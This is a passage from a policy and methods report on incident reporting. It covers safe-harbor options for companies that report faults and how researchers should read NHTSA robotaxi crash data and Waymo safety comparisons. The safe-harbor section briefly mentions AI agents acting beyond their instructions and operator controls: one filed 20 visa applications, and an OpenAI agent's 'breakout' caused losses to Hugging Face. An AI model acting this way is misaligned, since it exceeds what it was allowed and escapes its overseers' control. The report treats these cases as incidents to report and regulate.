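Lawmakers could make the protection for a company's report expire unless the company fixed the fault within 90 days or took the affected cars off the streets where it was likely to recur. If the protection expired, a later victim could use the report in court. This would give the company a legal reason to act on its own report, but engineers sometimes need longer than 90 days and might rush a bad fix to keep the protection.

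A safe harbor would also need an agreed definition of a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines it as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Anthropic's 20 visa applications arguably fit that definition, since the State Department processed none of them. Under the federal guidance, an agent causes an incident when it takes significant actions beyond its instructions and its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. The applications might therefore qualify for protection under one definition but not the other.

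### Waiving fines but not damages

Of the three proposals, this one is closest to what airlines have. A company that reports promptly and truthfully would avoid the regulator's fine for the underlying violation, but injured people could still sue and use their evidence. False or incomplete reports would still be penalized, so the proposal would not have protected Cruise when it left the dragging out of its report.

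The waiver might not change much for robotaxis, because fines are a small part of what a company can lose, as they were for Cruise. Companies would gain far more from a promise by the DMV not to suspend them over faults they had reported and were fixing. But that promise would probably need limits, since without them the DMV might have to leave a dangerous car on the road.

The same waiver would be more valuable for AI agents. Their failures during testing have so far caused few injuries that would support a large damages claim, and state penalties and court orders are a more immediate threat. If California had offered to waive civil penalties for developers that reported a breakout within days and answered follow-up questions, OpenAI would have had a reason to do both. The state could still have asked a court to order better safeguards, and Hugging Face could still have sued for its losses.

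| Shield | What the company avoids | What an injured person loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report but not the facts | Its own words as evidence | Reports that show what the company knew | Disputes over documents with two purposes |
| Near misses only | Evidence from events without victims | Earlier warnings of the same fault | Disputes over what counts as a near miss |
| Fines but not damages | Penalties for the underlying violation | Nothing directly | Little effect where damages or permits matter more |

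A state could combine a fine waiver with protection for the report, since they address different fears. For robotaxis, protecting the report while still publishing it has the stronger case, because companies already have to file one and video usually establishes what happened. For AI developers, lawmakers could start with the fine waiver, which deprives no one of evidence and is easy to withdraw if companies claim it only when a journalist is about to publish.

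## What researchers can and cannot conclude from public incident data

Outsiders use NHTSA's crash spreadsheet to count crashes, look for patterns and compare robotaxis with human drivers. Companies write almost all of the entries, and outside records can confirm only some of them, so how far outsiders can trust their results depends on which entries they use.

### What outsiders can check

| Field in the federal report | Independent source | What rests on the company's word |
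|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Police reports, local news | Little, though NHTSA removes the day |
| Place | Police reports, local news | Little, though NHTSA withholds the address |
| Worst injury | Police reports, lawsuits | Injuries that nobody told the police about |
| Air bags | Police reports, photographs | Little |
| System engaged | The car's log, which outsiders see only through a lawsuit or investigation | Almost everything |
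| Speed before the crash | Video or recorder data, in a few cases | Almost everything |
| Narrative | Video, witnesses and police reports, for visible events | What the software did, and why |
| Operating conditions | Weather records, maps | Whether the company designed the system for those conditions |

Researchers can also compare a report's narrative with its structured entries. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read the narratives of ADS crashes and checked its answers against the companies' structured entries. When those entries recorded an air bag deployment, at least 18% of the narratives did not mention it. The narratives left out the injury in at least 7.5% of injury crashes, and the police in at least 46% of crashes involving police. These omissions may not be concealment, since the company reported the same facts elsewhere on the form. But anyone who reads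 only the narratives will underestimate how severe the crashes were.

The narratives also seem to affect who appears to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, the structured entries on where the vehicles touched implied that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The model was instructed to judge only from the points of contact and to ignore fault, but it labeled the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26. Jang attributes this to the influence of the company's framing on the model. The sample is small and the model makes other mistakes, but the result is what one would expect if companies word their narratives with blame in mind.

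Researchers can draw wrong conclusions even from accurate entries. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the automated car, and 159 in which one took away the other vehicle. The automated car was usually the one standing still, so damage alone would not produce that difference. Fleet operators often tow a car because it can't resume driving itself, even if only a sensor is broken. Companies also fill in the same field differently. For a car with nobody on board, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and only one from all other companies combined.

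Other records fill some of these gaps, and each has its own weakness.

| Source | Who produces it | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | An officer | Place, time, visible injuries and damage | The officer usually can't tell whether the system was on |
| Recall filing | The company | Confirming a fault and the number of vehicles affected | The company words the explanation |
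| Accident-board docket | NTSB investigators | Detailed facts about one crash | The NTSB investigates very few crashes |
| Insurance claims | Injured people and insurers | Counting harm without relying on crash reports | Insurers rarely publish them, and some people never claim |
| Court exhibits | The company, under legal compulsion | What the company knew and recorded | Lawyers select them, usually years later |
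| Company safety page | The company | Mileage | The company chooses what to publish |

Two records that agree may share a source. In the San Francisco collision, part of the police report would come from the company's own remote agent, so agreement between that part and the company's narrative would be very weak evidence that either is accurate.

### Why the missing data are not missing at random

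Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that an entry is missing depends on what it would have contained. The incident record has this problem because severity, technology and legal risk all influence which incidents are missing. If a computer fault had instead deleted every tenth crash report, the remaining reports would still show the right mix of crashes.

Minor crashes are easier to miss than serious ones, but some serious Level 2 crashes are missed too. NHTSA warns that a crash may never enter its data if the car recorded little and the owner did not mention that the system was on. Even a fatal crash can be missed this way, because a driver who dies cannot report that the system was on. Consumer Reports cites Ford's late discovery of two fatal crashes and wants NHTSA to state that a company able to receive crash data from its cars has a duty to look for reportable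 crashes.

The published narratives are not a random sample either. Tesla redacts nearly all of its Level 2 narratives, so a study of the readable ones would mostly describe other companies' cars. Collecting ten times as many reports in the same way would make the study more precise but no less biased.

Suppose two robotaxi companies each drive 10 million miles and have 100 crashes, a true rate of 10 per million miles. One reports 90% of its crashes and the other 60%. Their published rates are 9 and 6, so the more candid company appears to crash 50% more often than its equally safe rival.

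A reader who doesn't know the reporting rates can still work out how much they would have to differ to change the ranking. If one company has a published rate of 6 and its rival has a rate of 9, the first is safer unless the share of incidents it reports is less than two-thirds of its rival's share. A difference that large seems unlikely for serious crashes of two robotaxi fleets under constant monitoring, but it is entirely plausible for two makers of Level 2 cars when only one receives crash alerts.

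### Estimating the total from two lists

Researchers can compare a company's crash reports with a second list to estimate how many crashes are missing from both. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes in a city. Researchers independently find 50 from police records, news stories and videos, and 40 of these are also on the company's list, so the company reported 80% of the crashes they found. If it reported the same share of all its crashes, it had about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 90 different crashes, so about 10 are on neither.

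Researchers can estimate the total number of crashes from a company's list and their own by multiplying the sizes of the two lists and dividing by the number of crashes that appear on both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a crash more likely to be on the other. Severe crashes break that assumption because both the company and the researchers are more likely to notice them, so the same two lists could come from a larger total than the method estimates.

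| | True number | Company reports | Researchers find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes | 40 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Minor crashes | 90 | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| All crashes | 130 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The estimate is still 100, but the true total is 130, so the company reported 62% of its crashes, not the 80% that the estimate implies. Estimating severe and minor crashes separately gives the correct totals, 40 and 90. With real data, that would probably remove only part of the error, because a minor crash outside a busy bar is more likely to reach both lists than one on an empty street at 4 a.m. A news story can also alert the company to a crash that it then has to report, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low.

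Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the missing day and street address cause researchers to overlook five genuine matches, the overlap falls to 35 and the estimate rises to 114. These errors could cancel out, but a researcher cannot tell whether they do.

Giving bounds is often more honest than giving a single estimate. In this example, there were at least 90 crashes, because that many are on one list or the other. The lists don't set a maximum, so the researcher has to assume one and say so. If the company reported at least half its crashes, there were at most 160. Over 10 million miles, that gives a rate between 9 and 16 per million. If the mileage could also be off by a million either way, the range widens to about 8 to 18.

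Researchers can still draw some conclusions from such a wide range. If human drivers on the same streets have 25 comparable crashes per million miles, the company's crash rate is lower under every assumption in the range. But if the human rate is 12, the data cannot show which is lower.

### NHTSA's warnings about its own data

NHTSA tells users not to assume the reports are statistically representative of all crashes. A first report may contain unverified or incomplete information. NHTSA also warns that duplicates, misclassified systems and missing mileage can easily make a simple count unreliable.

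A company may file several versions of a report, and two companies may report the same crash, as GM and Cruise did with Cruise's crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, so counting records would have overstated the total by 73%. About a quarter of the 977 incidents were also unsuitable because they happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash, such as when a parking gate's arm came down on the car.

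NHTSA provides an incident number that links duplicate reports. Jang found that it already connected hundreds of reports from pairs of companies such as Cruise and GM, and missed only five pairs, contrary to Teoh and colleagues' complaint that it linked only reports from the same company. NHTSA warns that the number may be wrong or unavailable where a report has errors, so researchers should use it and then check for duplicates it missed.

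The entry for the type of system can also be wrong or missing. When a company enters "Unknown, see Narrative," NHTSA leaves the report out of its charts and puts it in a separate file. If the company has also redacted the narrative, readers cannot use it to identify the type of system.

Without mileage data, it is hard to tell whether a fleet has more incidents because it is more dangerous or because it is bigger. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' association, argues that this limits the data's usefulness for analysis. IIHS (2026) sees the same problem but asked NHTSA to fix it by requiring monthly mileage reports by location. Scanlon notes in a 2026 conference paper that, for some technologies, only the developers can supply the necessary information.

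Changes in the reporting rules also make incident data harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 ADS incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and rates the trend as increasing. That rating fairly describes the total, but not the risk per mile. Waymo's cars drove about 40 million miles without a driver in 2024, and estimates based on its announcements suggest around 120 million in 2025. By those estimates, Waymo's driverless mileage tripled while incidents across all companies less than doubled.

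In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so part of the large apparent improvement in robotaxi safety comes from the new rules. A researcher comparing crashes before and after the change should count only those that companies had to report throughout, such as those in which an air bag deployed.

The spreadsheet also omits dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency lists one complaint, three social media reports, and no crashes.

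### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for a useful comparison with human drivers. The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), was written by Waymo researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's safety page uses the same methods and now covers 271.3 million miles.

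The study by Teoh and colleagues is the most useful check on this work, because insurers fund IIHS and Waymo does not employ its researchers. Insurance claims provide a different kind of check, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a claims comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re.

| Comparison | Authors' employers | Miles | Waymo compared with human drivers | Treatment of unreported human crashes |
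|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study (2025) | Waymo | 56.7 million | Fewer injury crashes, especially at intersections | Adds an estimate for injury crashes |
| Waymo's safety page | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries | Adds an estimate for all injury crashes, but not for serious ones |
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes | Excludes Waymo crashes that people would not normally report |
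| Insurance claims | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Uses claims instead of police reports |

Human drivers don't report around half of their crashes to the police, or a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo has to report far smaller collisions, so a direct comparison would be unfair to Waymo. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human injury crash rate by 47%. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may vary between cities.

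The choice of streets matters even more. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since dense city streets have more crashes. Its cars still had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own benchmark and 76% fewer by that of Teoh and colleagues.

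### How much the IIHS result could change

Teoh and colleagues read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They kept 159 of 736 crashes across all companies, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. Vague narratives can skew this method's results. IIHS told NHTSA that "minor damage" sometimes obviously meant a scratched bumper and sometimes seemed to mean something more like a broken rear windshield. A company that describes serious damage vaguely could therefore have more of its crashes excluded and look safer.

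Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers coded as reportable, 42% of those they coded as "maybe," and 16% of the much larger group they excluded. These percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 in the study's final count. The researchers considered their method conservative because the first two percentages were low, but that reasoning leaves out the police-involved crashes in the excluded group.

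If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. Using 83 instead of 64 would reduce the gap with human drivers from 68% to 59%. But 83 may be too high for this comparison, since an officer can attend a crash without filing the kind of report that state databases count.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers' 4.06 |
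|---|---|---|---|
| Only those coded as clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly reportable and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those plus an estimated 49 excluded crashes involving police | 113 | 2.26 | 44% lower |

The study's margin of error, 60% to 75%, accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the researchers misjudged the narratives. The range from 44% to 88% better shows how much the result depends on their judgment. The difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they considered too minor, or if Waymo had hidden that many reportable crashes or exaggerated its mileage threefold. None of these is plausible, so the conclusion that Waymo crashed less than the average human driver on these streets looks secure.

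The evidence on injuries is a little harder to interpret because a crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often ADS and human crashes injure someone. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless robotaxis also add traffic.

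Rates of rare outcomes, such as fatal crashes, remain uncertain. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million. Waymo had none, but a driver as dangerous as those humans would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none. Human drivers at that rate would have had about six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has now driven, which is only just enough for a rough comparison.

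The results for cyclists show how much the extra mileage helps. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists. They estimated a rate 19% above the human rate, but the margin of error ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo's own page covers five times the distance and lists 9 crashes with injured cyclists, against an expected 65. This is much stronger evidence, though it comes from the company.

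None of this applies to other companies, whose mileage is missing. Jang tried to include them by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. ADS crashes were less likely than human crashes to involve a single vehicle, and in severe rear-end crashes the automated car was rarely the striking vehicle. But the mix doesn't show how often cars crash. If a fleet hit poles as often as human drivers do but was rear-ended more often, single-vehicle crashes would still be a smaller share of its total.

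### Critics and replies

In January 2026, the transportation writer David Zipper wrote that we don't know whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers (*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*). That still seems right for the industry as a whole, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also reports that companies have no common standard for their safety claims. But the case for withholding judgment is now much weaker for Waymo.

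The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view. It quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who couldn't think of any obvious crash statistics that Waymo should release but doesn't. Lee agreed that it would be better if outsiders did some of the analyses that only Waymo's researchers had done. Waymo's researchers also produce many of the crash rates for human drivers that others use. Five Waymo employees wrote *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), which gives recent rates for freeways and city streets.

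Outsiders can repeat much of Waymo's safety analysis, because its safety page lists the federal report number of every crash it counts, but they cannot check the mileage in the same way. They also may not know about every serious injury, because Waymo classifies these from police reports and marks the severity as unknown if it can't obtain a report in time. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries against an expected 58, a 95% reduction. If five unknown cases also turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 86%.

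Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* criticizes the sizes of the data sets and how much cleaning IIHS had to do. The cleaning introduces judgment, but without it the study would have counted duplicates and incidents involving parking gates. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles and Waymo only 50 million, but that difference is not a problem in itself, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group. Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to compare overall rates, but too few to compare most individual crash types.

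Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that Waymo is safer than the average human driver but argues that this standard is too low. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating that average does not make a robotaxi safe. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be informative, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Better crash data also would not settle how safe a robotaxi ought to be.

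### How to cite the data

These rules would prevent most of the errors above:

- Give the months that the data cover and the date of the download, and do not draw a trend across June 2025 unless the crashes were reportable under both sets of rules.
- Say whether a figure counts reports or crashes, and how you removed duplicates.
- Keep ADS and Level 2 crashes apart, and check how each company fills in a field before using it to select crashes.
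- Treat a reported total as a minimum. If you estimate the true total, give a range and the assumption behind its upper end.
- Do not rank companies by their number of crashes. If you calculate a rate, name whoever supplied the mileage.
- Write "Tesla reported that the car was stationary," not "the car was stationary," unless another source confirms it.
- Write that a system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, not that it caused the crash or was driving at impact.
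- When comparing robotaxis with people, state the severity of the crashes, the streets, the treatment of unreported human crashes and the authors' employer.
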